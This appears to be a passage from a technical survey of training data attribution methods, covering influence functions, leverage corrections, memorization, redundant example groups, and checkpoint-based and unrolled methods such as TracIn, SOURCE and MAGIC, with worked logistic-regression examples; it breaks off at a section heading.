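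On every dataset and measure, the rescaled scores were much closer to the results of retraining than the ordinary scores were. They mostly agreed with the full Newton step, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects. The rescaled scores were less accurate on the sound data than on the other datasets.

The size of the improvement depended on leverage, as the theory predicts. On a set of movie reviews with 512 features, ordinary and rescaled influence functions gave similar results when there were far more reviews than features. As Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of reviews, the ordinary ones became less accurate, while the rescaled ones largely kept their accuracy. On the photographs of dogs and fish, ordinary influence functions were accurate only with a strong penalty, which adds curvature in every direction and so lowers each example's share of the curvature.

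In another experiment, Rubinstein and Hopkins tested a case almost identical to the mislabelled automobile. The training data for trucks and automobiles contained one mislabelled image, and they estimated how removing it would change the model's logit for that image. They repeated this with different images and compared the estimates with the results of full retraining. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled estimates were much closer. This is the most direct evidence here because it measures how removing a single example affects an output that depends heavily on that example.

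The rescaling factor also suggests an answer to the open question from Koh and colleagues. The factor is never below 1, which explains the underestimation. The ranking stays about the same when most examples have similar factors, because their scores are too small by about the same ratio, but it can be wrong when the factors differ. For instance, an example with a score of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.9 has a corrected score of 5, while one with a score of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.1 has a corrected score of 1.

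The ranking failed for cats and dogs. The ratio of estimated to true effect varied widely between sets chosen in different ways, so a larger estimate did not reliably mean a larger effect. The rescaled scores remained accurate. A good rank correlation over many groups is therefore weak evidence that a memorized example is ranked correctly, because its leverage is probably unusual.

The method treats each removed example as if all the others stayed, so copies that can replace one another still score near zero. The theory and experiments cover convex models. The method also needs the inverse Hessian, which Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge can be infeasible to compute for very large models.

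*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyzes how much more accurate the Newton step is in logistic regression with d Gaussian features and n examples, where n is much larger than d². For one randomly chosen example, the Newton step's error in the parameters scales as d/n², and the influence function's as d^1.5/n². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of √d, or about 23 for 512 features.

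The same paper adds a second correction for removing many examples at random. It multiplies the summed scores by n/(n−k), where k is the number removed. In experiments on synthetic data and movie reviews, this made the estimates about as accurate as full Newton steps. The factor is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

### Memorized examples in neural networks

Leverage matters for neural networks only if they contain many examples that they fit without support from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this without using gradients. Their memorization score compares models trained with and without an example:

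memorization score = (chance of predicting example i's label when training includes it) − (chance when training excludes it)

The memorization score measures the leave-one-out effect of an example on its own prediction. A score near 0 means the model can learn to predict the label from the other examples, or gets it wrong either way. A score near 1 means the model predicts the label only if it has trained on the example.

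Retraining once without each example would have taken millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was then in the training set of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest, so they could use the same networks to score every example. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes.

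About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a score of at least 0.3. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, while the low-scoring images were more typical. Because each training set also lacked 30% of the other images, the scores are probably somewhat higher than the effects of removing one image from the full set.

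Memorized images also affected predictions for other images. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but most of the others only looked very similar.

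Retraining on CIFAR-100 without the training images from its pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy.

The scores count correct predictions, not confident ones, so they don't prove that the networks gave every memorized label a probability near 1. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) provides more direct evidence by measuring the change in loss. It describes 100 models, each trained on 32,000 of 40,000 examples, and reports scores for the examples containing the rare digit 9. Including such an example in training lowered its loss by 2.41 on average, far more than the typical training loss, though the effect varied widely (standard deviation 7.54). On average, then, these examples had a low loss, and so a short gradient, only because the model had trained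 on them.

### Applying the correction to deep networks

A result from Feldman and Zhang suggests that calculating leverage in the last layer alone, treated as a logistic regression, would miss most memorized examples. When they took features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets, the number of images with a memorization score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38.

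The earlier layers had already moved each memorized image close to others with the same label. The last layer could then predict the label without training on the image, so the image presumably had little leverage there. The accuracy of rescaled influence functions with fixed features is therefore little evidence of how well they work for examples that a network memorizes in its earlier layers.

Leverage can in principle be calculated for the whole network. Rubinstein and Hopkins state in their later paper that rescaled influence functions remain efficient for networks built from ReLU units, a common component whose output is piecewise linear. Geertsema and Geertsema compute a closely related quantity, the sensitivity of every prediction to every training target. For a network trained on a million examples, computing one prediction's sensitivities to all the targets took less than 0.2 seconds,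 after about five minutes of preparation.

Geertsema and Geertsema checked these sensitivities by changing training targets and refitting small networks on three datasets. The changes predicted from the sensitivities explained at least 99% of the variation in the true changes, while influence functions did worse than predicting the average change. They don't regard this as a fault in influence functions, which estimate the effect of changing an example's weight rather than its target. The tests show that a neural network's predictions can remain sensitive to targets it fits closely, but they don't measure how well a leverage correction would predict the effect of removing an example.

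The Hessian of a deep network further complicates the leverage correction. *Under the Influence* notes that the loss surface is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The calculated leverage can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is no longer a simple share. TRAK sidesteps this problem by dropping the denominator 1−h_i.

According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), researchers typically replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping makes the inverse stable, but it also hides the low curvature that identifies a memorized example. In the isolated case with m = 6, damping of 0.01 lowers the calculated leverage from 0.86 to 0.19. The influence function then estimates the example's effect as 0.19, and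 dividing by 1−h raises the estimate only to 0.24, while the true effect is 6. Even damping as small as the penalty, about 0.0004, would halve the corrected estimate to 3.

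## Groups of similar examples that make one another easy to predict

The leverage correction can't reveal the importance of an example whose close copies stay in the training set, because those copies preserve the prediction when the example is removed. Copies also shrink one another's gradients, since each update on one makes the model more confident about all of them. In a model trained with a penalty on large parameters, the penalty pulls the copies' logit down and their combined gradients offset that pull, so each copy contributes less when there are more of them. A large group can therefore determine a prediction even though every member has a gradient close to zero.

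As with the handwritten zeros, each member's near-zero leave-one-out score may be correct. But the sum of these scores is a poor estimate of the group's effect, and low individual scores are not evidence that the group doesn't matter.

### Ten identical examples

The size of the mistake is easy to calculate in logistic regression with the same penalty as before. Suppose the training set contains ten identical examples with a feature vector of length 1, orthogonal to the features of all the other examples. Each copy pushes the shared logit m up with strength 1−p, so training stops where

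10(1−p) = λm

If λ is about 0.0041, this happens at m = 6, where p = 0.9975. A single copy under the same penalty would reach a logit of only 4.07, and its loss derivative would be nearly seven times as large.

Removing one copy leaves nine, and solving 9(1−p) = λm gives a logit of 5.91. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.09. Removing all ten leaves only the penalty, so the logit falls from 6 to 0. The influence function gives each copy

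(1−p) / (10p(1−p) + λ) = m / (10(1 + pm))

which is 0.086. Each copy has a leverage that is also about 0.086, and dividing by 1−h raises its score to 0.094.

| Copies removed | True fall in the logit | Sum of influence functions | Sum with leverage correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 1.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Both methods accurately estimate the effect of removing one copy, but they underestimate the effect of removing all ten by a factor of more than six. With nine copies removed, the model still gives the label a probability of 0.98. Removing the tenth then lowers the logit by more than two thirds of its original value.

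The leverage correction raises the scores only slightly here. Leverage is a share of the curvature, so each of ten identical examples can have a leverage of at most a tenth, and the correction can raise its score by at most a ninth. The group supplies 0.857 of the curvature in its direction. Dividing the summed score by 1−0.857 instead of 1−0.086 gives exactly 6, the Newton step for removing the whole group.

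Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove the corresponding result for linear regression, where it holds exactly for retraining. If c identical examples each have leverage h, then

group effect / leave-one-out effect = c(1−h) / (1−ch)

This ratio is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. For the ten copies, the Newton step for the group is 64 times the Newton step for one. Statisticians have long known this problem as "masking", in which outliers hide one another from tests that examine them one at a time.

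Hu and colleagues also show that such groups can make a search for the most influential examples fail. They construct a small regression in which removing the two points with the largest leave-one-out effects changes the prediction less than removing a different pair, which are close together and have high leverage. Ranking points by leave-one-out effect therefore selects the wrong pair even when the effects are exact. Refitting the model after each removal and choosing the next example from the new scores helps in some other cases, and it selected more influential sets in their tests on real data. It fails here because the first choice is wrong and the procedure never reverses a choice.

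Rubinstein and Hopkins exclude large redundant groups from their theorem on rescaled influence functions by assuming incoherence, meaning that the curvature contributions of any two examples overlap by at most a small amount δ. They expect this in high dimensions, where the gradients and Hessians of different examples are likely to be nearly orthogonal. For identical copies, the overlap equals the leverage h. The theorem covers removing at most 1/(2δC) examples, where C is the largest correction factor 1/(1−h) in the training set. With δ = 0.086 and C = 1.09, it covers removing five copies but not ten. Within that range, it bounds the gap between the summed scores and the Newton step for the whole set, but does not directly bound the gap between the summed scores and the effect of retraining.

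### Shortcuts and backdoors

Examples that aren't identical can still make one another easy to predict if they share a feature that is easy to learn and reliably predicts their label. Suppose most of the ship photographs in a training set carry the same agency's watermark and no other photographs do. A network can learn the watermark long before it learns what ships look like. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it lets the network predict the training labels without learning the property they are supposed to describe.

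Once the network relies on the watermark, it predicts all the marked photographs confidently, including those it has rarely seen, so their losses and gradients shrink together. Leaving one photograph out of training has little effect on the network's predictions because hundreds of others show the same mark, but together the photographs determine what the network predicts for a marked picture of a car.

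In a backdoor attack, the attacker deliberately creates such a group by planting examples that share a distinctive trigger and a chosen label, so that the model will later predict that label when the trigger appears. The trigger has to be consistent for the attack to work, and this consistency also makes the examples redundant, as with the 150 handwritten zeros.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this redundancy in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. They added a trigger to 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained image networks on random subsets of the data, and recorded the probability that each network gave to the attacker's label for a test image with the trigger. This probability rose from near 0 to near 1 as the subset grew from 10% to 50% of the data, and adding the rest made no difference. A random half contains about 25 of the images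 with the trigger, so the attack didn't need all 50.

However, when a probability is close to 1, the logit can change with little effect on the probability. Removing five of the ten identical copies lowers their logit by 0.59 but their probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9955. A flat probability curve therefore shows that the prediction is secure, but the logit may still have changed.

### Dividing the logit among the copies

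Representer points give a different result for the ten copies, because they divide the test example's logit among the training examples. Once training has fully converged, each copy's term is its loss derivative divided by the penalty λ. Both numbers are small, but their ratio is 0.00247/0.00412 = 0.6, so the ten terms add up to 6, the whole logit.

The sum equals the group effect here because no other example contributes to this logit. Each term is still far larger than the leave-one-out effect of 0.09.

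Even when a decisive group's contribution is split exactly among its examples, each example can rank low. If 150 similar images together supply a logit of 6, each gets 0.04. A single photograph with a larger loss and some similarity to the test image could get 0.1 and rank above all of them, although it contributes less than 2% as much as the group.

In a deep network, the split may not be exact, because dividing by a small penalty magnifies any remaining imbalance in the gradient. Suppose training on the ten copies had stopped early, at a logit of 5. Then 1−p would be 0.0067, each copy's term would be 1.6, and the terms would add up to 16, more than three times the actual logit. Yeh and colleagues therefore require a high-precision solution, and after ordinary training they fine-tune the last layer with an optimizer that can reach one.

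That step is a problem for a model that someone else has already trained, perhaps without the penalty. Yeh and colleagues point out that retraining it with a penalty could lead to a solution that behaves differently, so they instead fit the last layer to the existing model's outputs. The loss derivative then measures the gap between the two models' probabilities instead of the gap between a prediction and its label, so the terms explain a close imitation of the original model.

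Even if the last layer has converged perfectly, the features it uses were still learned from the same training data. A network trained without the handwritten zeros might never develop a feature for a pale ring on a black background, and would then represent a test zero differently. The split can show how the last layer uses the features, but not what the group contributed to creating them. The results on memorized images in CIFAR-100 suggest that this contribution is often the important one.

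### Estimating the removal of a whole group

Other methods try to estimate the group effect directly. For the ten copies, let r = 0.857 be their combined leverage. The Newton step for the whole group divides the summed influence functions by 1−r, which is the same as multiplying them by an infinite series:

1/(1−r) = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

Ordinary influence functions keep only the 1. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposes a second-order estimate that also keeps the r, provided the group is a small part of the training set. The estimate comes from expanding the new parameters in powers of the change in the group's weight. The squared term contains the group's Hessian multiplied by its summed gradients, so it includes the overlap between each pair of members.

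For the ten copies, this raises the estimate from 0.86 to 1.6, still well below the true effect of 6. The series converges slowly when r is near 1, and getting within 10% of the true effect would take 15 terms. The method therefore helps least with groups that supply nearly all the curvature in their own direction, which is where the underestimate is worst.

Basu and colleagues also assume that the loss has a small third derivative, meaning that its curvature changes little as the parameters move. This is a poor assumption for confident examples, because their curvature rises steeply as their predicted probability falls. The rise makes even the full Newton step inaccurate. When nine of ten copies are removed, the Newton step predicts that the logit will fall by 3.4, but it actually falls by 1.9, because the curvature of the remaining copy's loss increases as its probability drops.

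Basu and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on handwritten digits and compared the estimated effects of removing groups of examples from a single class with the results of retraining. Adding a second-order term to the estimates improved their correlation with the retraining results by at least 15% at every group size. For a small neural network, both the ordinary and second-order estimates were too low, and neither correlated significantly with the retraining results. Most of these tests used a misclassified test example, which has a large gradient, so they provide little evidence about cases where the test prediction is also confident.

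*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the estimated parameter shift but improves the estimate of its effect on the test loss by adding a term for the loss's curvature. This term is a sum of interactions, one for each pair of group members. Similar examples with the same label have a positive interaction, so the estimated effect of removing a group of them is larger than the sum of their individual estimates. Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, using groups chosen to contain similar examples. The new term gave the highest rank correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67. The second-order term from Basu and colleagues was unstable, which Heo and colleagues attribute to jumps that a neural network's solution can make as the weights of the training examples change.

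These gains may not carry over to groups that the model already predicts confidently. In logistic regression, the interaction between two examples contains the product of their loss derivatives, which are both small when the model is confident. If the test example is another copy of the ten, removing the group raises its loss by 0.69. The plain sum predicts a rise of 0.0021, and adding the interaction term raises the prediction to only 0.0030. Heo and colleagues measured average loss over a held-out test set, which normally includes examples the model is less sure about.

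The same redundancy can make influence methods overestimate the benefit of adding similar examples. Two near-duplicates may each look valuable, but adding both helps little more than adding one. Heo and colleagues selected 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores gave an average result of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Penalizing each candidate for its overlap with the examples already chosen raised the average to 66.9.

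*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) does correct the parameter shift. Its method divides the group into clusters, computes the ordinary estimated shift for each, and subtracts the removed examples' curvature before choosing how far to move in each of these directions. For the ten copies, one cluster gives the full Newton step of 6. In logistic regression on photographs of dogs and fish, with 30% of the data removed, using two clusters raised the share of variance explained from 0.891 to 0.945.

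That figure comes from random groups, which are much less redundant than a set of near-copies. The reference was also a calculation that removes the group while keeping the model's other predictions and its parameters close to what they were, rather than retraining. Choi and colleagues found that ordinary estimates tended to have larger errors for groups whose members had more varied scores. The variation in scores can't be used to detect redundancy, though, because identical copies have identical scores and their summed estimate can still be far too low.

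### Retraining on small subsets

Researchers can train on subsets small enough that most of a group is often missing, instead of modelling how its members replace one another. An example that has no effect when the model trains on the full set may have a large effect in such a subset.

Lin and colleagues define the average marginal effect of an example as the expected change in a model's output from adding it to a random subset. They draw an inclusion probability, then include each of the other examples with that probability, so the subsets range from small to large. If the probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a team.

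We can find the Shapley value of each of the ten copies by adding them one at a time. The first raises the logit by 4.07, the second by 0.57 and the tenth by 0.09. A copy is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so its Shapley value is the average of the ten increases, 0.6. This matches the representer value, since both methods divide a logit of 6 among ten identical examples. But retraining a deep network also lets its features change, which representer points treat as fixed.

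Lin and colleagues estimate the effects of all training examples at once, using a regression that assumes only a few of them matter. In the test with the 50 planted images, 96.9% of the examples the regression selected were planted, and it found 54.4% of the planted images. This took roughly 12,500 training runs. In another test, with three triggers on 20 images each, it mostly selected images with the same trigger as the test example, so it can also distinguish between groups.

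*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses training subsets of a fixed size. A datamodel is a simple function, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's output on one test example from the list of training examples included. A linear datamodel gives each training example a weight and predicts the sum of the included examples' weights plus a constant. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths.

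The subset size determines which groups can be detected. If each of the other nine copies has a 50% chance of being in the subset, adding a copy raises the logit by 0.2 on average. At 10%, the average rise is 1.9, because there is a good chance that the subset contains no other copy. The scores of the ten copies then add up to 19, far more than the true group effect of 6. Small subsets therefore help reveal a redundant group but can greatly exaggerate its effect in the full training set.

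Ilyas and colleagues saw this difference for one CIFAR-10 test image. The datamodel fitted to random tenths of the training set gave its highest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted to random halves missed. They argue that small subsets work less well when a prediction depends on just a few unusual images, because most small subsets leave out those images along with much of the other data, and the regression may then spread their effect over many other examples. So no single subset size works well for both a memorized image and a large redundant group.

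Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. For a fifth of the 300 test images they examined, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough. The best search guided by influence functions, TracIn or feature similarity needed more than 600 images to reach the same fraction. When they retrained networks without the sets the datamodels had identified, the networks on average misclassified the corresponding test image in over 90% of cases.

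## Examples learned early whose gradients have since vanished

Retraining on subsets can reveal important examples whose final gradients are close to zero, but it takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. The original run also contains evidence about these examples. An example the model now predicts confidently usually had a much larger gradient before the model learned it, and it may have moved the parameters a long way then. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out in their survey that such an example can look uninfluential by the end of training. Dynamic methods are designed to recover the earlier parameter movement, which static methods miss.

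### One isolated example, step by step

Consider again a logistic regression in which one training example has a feature vector of length 1 that is orthogonal to all the others. This time there is no penalty, and gradient descent stops after a fixed number of steps. The example's logit m starts at 0, and each step raises it by the learning rate η times the size of the loss derivative:

m_(t+1) = m_t + η(1−p_t)

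No other example affects this logit, so after T steps

m_T = Σ_t η(1−p_t), over all T steps

The step contributions add up exactly to the final logit. Without the example, the logit would have stayed at 0, so the sum is also the exact leave-one-out effect on the logit. With a learning rate of 1, training goes like this:

| Steps taken | Logit m (the true effect) | Contribution of the next step |
|---|---|---|
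| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |

The first 100 steps contribute two thirds of the final logit. By the end of training, the gradient is 500 times smaller than at the start, and a plain dot product of final gradients uses only this last value.

### What checkpoints miss

If the test example is a copy of the training example and the output is its logit, the terms of this sum are the ones TracIn adds up. TracIn normally uses the test loss instead, which multiplies each term by 1−p_test. For a copy, each term is then η(1−p_t)². Over 1,000 steps these terms add up to 0.76, close to the true fall in loss of 0.69. The excess comes from the first few steps, which are too large for the small-step approximation to be accurate. TracIn's estimate of the example's influence is therefore roughly right, even though the example's final loss is only 0.001.

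Almost all of that credit comes from the start of training, with the first ten steps contributing 0.66 of the 0.76. TracInCP can easily miss it. Suppose checkpoints are saved after steps 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000. Even if we multiply each checkpoint's term by 100 to account for the steps between checkpoints, the total is only 0.016, about 2% of the TracIn score.

Late checkpoints explain only part of the shortfall. With the logit as the output, the same ten checkpoints recover 2.9 of the 6.9. The rest of the shortfall comes from the test gradient, because the test and training gradients both vanish when the model learns the two examples at the same time.

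Garima and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, and more often when it falls faster. They advise against checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, and say those from after convergence contribute little because their gradients are tiny. In their tests on handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did.

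Different checkpoints can also reveal different examples. Garima and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for 270 passes on data with some deliberately wrong labels, then looked for images with high self-influence. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from pass 30, and more of the mislabelled trucks with the one from pass 150. They think this is because the network learns different classes at different times.

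For ImageNet, Garima and colleagues used checkpoints from passes 30, 60 and 90 of a 90-pass run. If the network had learned an easy group of photographs in the first ten passes, they would probably have had small gradients at all three checkpoints. The paper didn't test this, but it follows from the formula. Even with five checkpoints per pass, TracInCP missed most of the handwritten zeros in many networks.

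TracIn's formula also assumes plain gradient descent, in which a short gradient produces a small step. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so a short gradient can still produce a large step. Garima and colleagues say the formula should change to match the optimizer, but they expect the practical form of TracInCP to stay the same. In a model trained with Adam, TracInCP may therefore underestimate even the steps it does cover.

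### Batch order and identical examples

TracIn counts only the steps that used an example, so the example's score depends on the order of the batches. Suppose the isolated example has an identical copy, and training alternates between the two, one per step. After 1,000 steps, the copy that went first has a TracIn score of 0.46 and the other has 0.30. With a learning rate of 10, the first copy's first update would raise the logit to 5, and the first term in the second copy's score would be more than 5,000 times smaller than the first term in the first copy's. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude in practice.

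TracIn describes one particular run, in which chance determined which copy of an example came first. TracInCP follows that run less faithfully, but it gives identical examples identical scores, which are closer to the average over many random orders. This is probably why TracInCP found the handwritten zeros better than TracIn did. TracIn would have assigned most of the influence to the zeros in the earliest batches and little to the rest.

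TracInCP isn't always better than TracIn, which found mislabelled handwritten digits slightly faster in an experiment by Garima and colleagues. Mislabelled examples tend to keep large gradients for much of training, so it may matter less which of them came first.

### Differentiating through training

TracIn measures how much an example's updates changed the test loss at the time. It ignores how those updates affected the later ones. Unrolled differentiation includes these effects by calculating how the final parameters would respond if the example had a slightly different weight throughout training. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to that weight. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a recursion for it that amounts to

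r_(t+1) = r_t − η H_t r_t − η g_i(t)

where H_t is the Hessian for the current batch, and the last term appears only when the batch includes example i. The last term adds the example's latest gradient. The middle term changes the effect of its earlier gradients, usually shrinking it in directions where the loss curves upwards.

For the isolated example, the curvature is p(1−p), and r estimates how much removing the example changes the logit. This estimate is 1.1 after ten steps and 1.0 after both 100 and 1,000 steps, while the true effect rises from 2.3 to 6.9. So even the exact derivative underestimates the effect of removing a confidently predicted example, by a factor of almost seven after 1,000 steps.

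The calculation includes the early gradients, but the middle term shrinks them. By the end of training, the first step's contribution has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.001, roughly the same as the last step's. This shrinkage is correct for a small change in the example's weight. Slightly smaller early steps would leave the model less confident, so the later gradients would be larger and almost make up the difference. Even with the example at half weight, the model would reach a logit of 6.2 on it. Removing the example also removes the later steps that would make up the difference, so the logit stays at 0.

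The derivative is more accurate when another example supports the same label. In the run with two alternating copies, removing one leaves 500 updates from the other and lowers the logit by 0.7, compared with the derivative's prediction of 0.5. With the logit as the output, TracIn gives each copy more than 3, and the two scores add up to the group effect of 6.9. The two methods therefore give different scores to examples learned early partly because the derivative estimates the effect of removing one example, while TracIn divides the group's effect among its members.

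Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the recursion to ordinary influence functions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss isn't convex. In the isolated example with a penalty of strength λ, the recursion settles where its two changes cancel:

r = (1−p) / (p(1−p) + λ)

This is the influence function from the earlier calculation, which gave 0.86 when the true effect was 6. After long enough training, a method that differentiates through the whole run can therefore give the same low score as one that uses only the end of the run.

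They also argue that a change in the average output is too narrow a definition of influence, because training on the same data with different random choices produces different models. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so a score for the average effect would miss most of that point's influence.

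### HyDRA and the missing Hessian

*HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HyDRA method. Its fast version uses the same recursion as the full version but omits the Hessian of the training examples' loss, keeping only the curvature from the penalty on large parameters. In one experiment, this made the calculation 971 times faster. The fast version stayed close to the full calculation, while influence functions added 11% to 16% to the approximation error. Tracking every training example at once requires storing a vector for each one, with as many entries as the model has parameters.

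Without the Hessian, early contributions no longer shrink. With no penalty, HyDRA gives the isolated example a score of 6.9 for the logit, which is exactly the true effect. This is something of a coincidence, since HyDRA is meant to approximate a derivative that equals 1.0. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error, but the bound has the penalty strength in its denominator, so it guarantees little when the penalty is weak.

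The result is exact here because no other example can replace the one removed. In most networks, many examples push the parameters in overlapping directions, and later training can undo or replace an early contribution. HyDRA would still count that contribution in full.

HyDRA uses the final test gradient at every step. When the output is the loss on a copy of the isolated example, its score is therefore only about 0.007, while the true rise in loss is 0.69. The test gradient is the same for every training example, so it doesn't change their ranking, but the scores are far too small to predict the change in loss.

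### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Full unrolling normally requires the parameters from every step. SOURCE, a method from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradients and the Hessian as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the example's average gradient by

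(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

Each later segment then multiplies the result by its own factor e^(−ηKσ). This factor is close to zero where the curvature is high, so the early contribution disappears there, but most of it survives where the curvature is low. With a single segment, the method is close to an ordinary influence function with damping.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, which made SOURCE about six times as expensive as influence functions with the same approximation of the Hessian. They tested it with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To calculate this score, they retrained networks on random subsets of the data, predicted each subset's effect by adding up the influence scores of its examples, and took the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. These are the results for a network trained on small pictures of clothing, using subsets with half of the data and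 scores from a single training run:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 |
| TracInCP | 0.20 |
| HyDRA | 0.16 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that an accurate approximation of the Hessian is important. Accounting for all of training is evidently not enough, because TracInCP and HyDRA both do this but scored lower than influence functions.

They also trained networks in two stages with different data and traced the final predictions back to the first-stage data. In one test, the network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees before training on digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE again did better than the other methods. This setup comes closer to testing attribution for examples learned early, but a network can forget its first-stage data during the second stage, so some of those examples may have had large gradients again by the end.

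None of these tests singles out confidently predicted examples. When the subsets left out just one training example, the correlations fell sharply for every method. Bae and colleagues attribute this to random differences between training runs. For the isolated example, the formulas suggest that SOURCE should score about 1.0 at best, since it approximates the same derivative. It may be less accurate than that, because the example's gradient shrinks more than 150-fold in the first third of training, but SOURCE treats it as constant within each segment. Bae and colleagues warn that this assumption may also fail when pre-training large language models, and suggest using more segments.

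### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative without these approximations. It starts from the gradient of the test output at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, then passes the gradient back through the update to the previous step. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the derivative for every training example at once.

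Attributing a single CIFAR-10 prediction this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the network, and each additional test example needs its own backward pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops the approach for many test examples together.

The result of retraining varies with the random starting point and the order of the data, and most influence methods predict the average result. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix both and predict how one specific model would have turned out with different data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the output then depends only on the data weights.

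With 1% of the training data removed at random, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC predicted both the size and the order of the changes in loss well. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for SOURCE, because Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by removing half the data and averaging over random training runs.

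MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data. They attribute this to approximating the output with a straight line when it is a curved function of the data weights. The same problem occurs on a small scale with the isolated example. Its derivative is exactly right at full weight, but extrapolating linearly to zero weight gives an effect of 1.0 instead of 6.9.

MAGIC could still make such errors despite its high scores. When each subset leaves out a random 1% of the data, each example is missing from only about one subset in a hundred. Even if a test prediction depended heavily on one memorized image, a bad estimate for that image would barely affect the correlation. Ilyas and Engstrom don't report results separately for confidently predicted examples, so it is unclear how often MAGIC underestimates them in real networks.

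MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights must cause only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. One simple solution is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. As Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge, the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. For examples learned early, that could be most of their effect. In the isolated case, skipping the first 100 steps would leave out two thirds of the logit.

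### Saving gradients during training

Another option is to save each example's gradient whenever training computes it, which avoids relying on saved checkpoints. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes a system that stores compressed gradients this way, along with the statistics needed for an approximate inverse Hessian. The system increased fine-tuning time by 2.6% for a language model with one billion parameters and by 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. It sums an example's gradients over all the steps that used the example. This keeps the large early gradients but makes the total depend on batch order, as with TracIn.

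Nautiyal compared these sums with final gradients in one fine-tuning run of GPT-2, using 1,000 examples from a sentiment classification task and 500 random subsets to measure LDS:

| Scoring method | Gradients summed over training | Final gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.087 ± 0.049 | 0.031 ± 0.067 |
| TRAK | 0.174 ± 0.066 | 0.097 ± 0.051 |

The summed gradients did better with both scoring methods, as one would expect if the final gradients had lost information. But the differences are only about as large as the standard deviations and come from a single run. Nautiyal concludes only that the saved gradients are no worse than the final ones.

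## Comparing gradient directions instead of gradient lengths

TracInCP and similar methods can include gradients from early in training, but the longest gradients still dominate their sums. Dividing each training example's loss gradient by its own length corrects for this more directly. The loss gradient is −(1−p_i) times the example's logit gradient, so the division cancels the factor 1−p_i exactly. The score then depends on how well the gradient's direction matches that of the test example's gradient.

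### RelatIF

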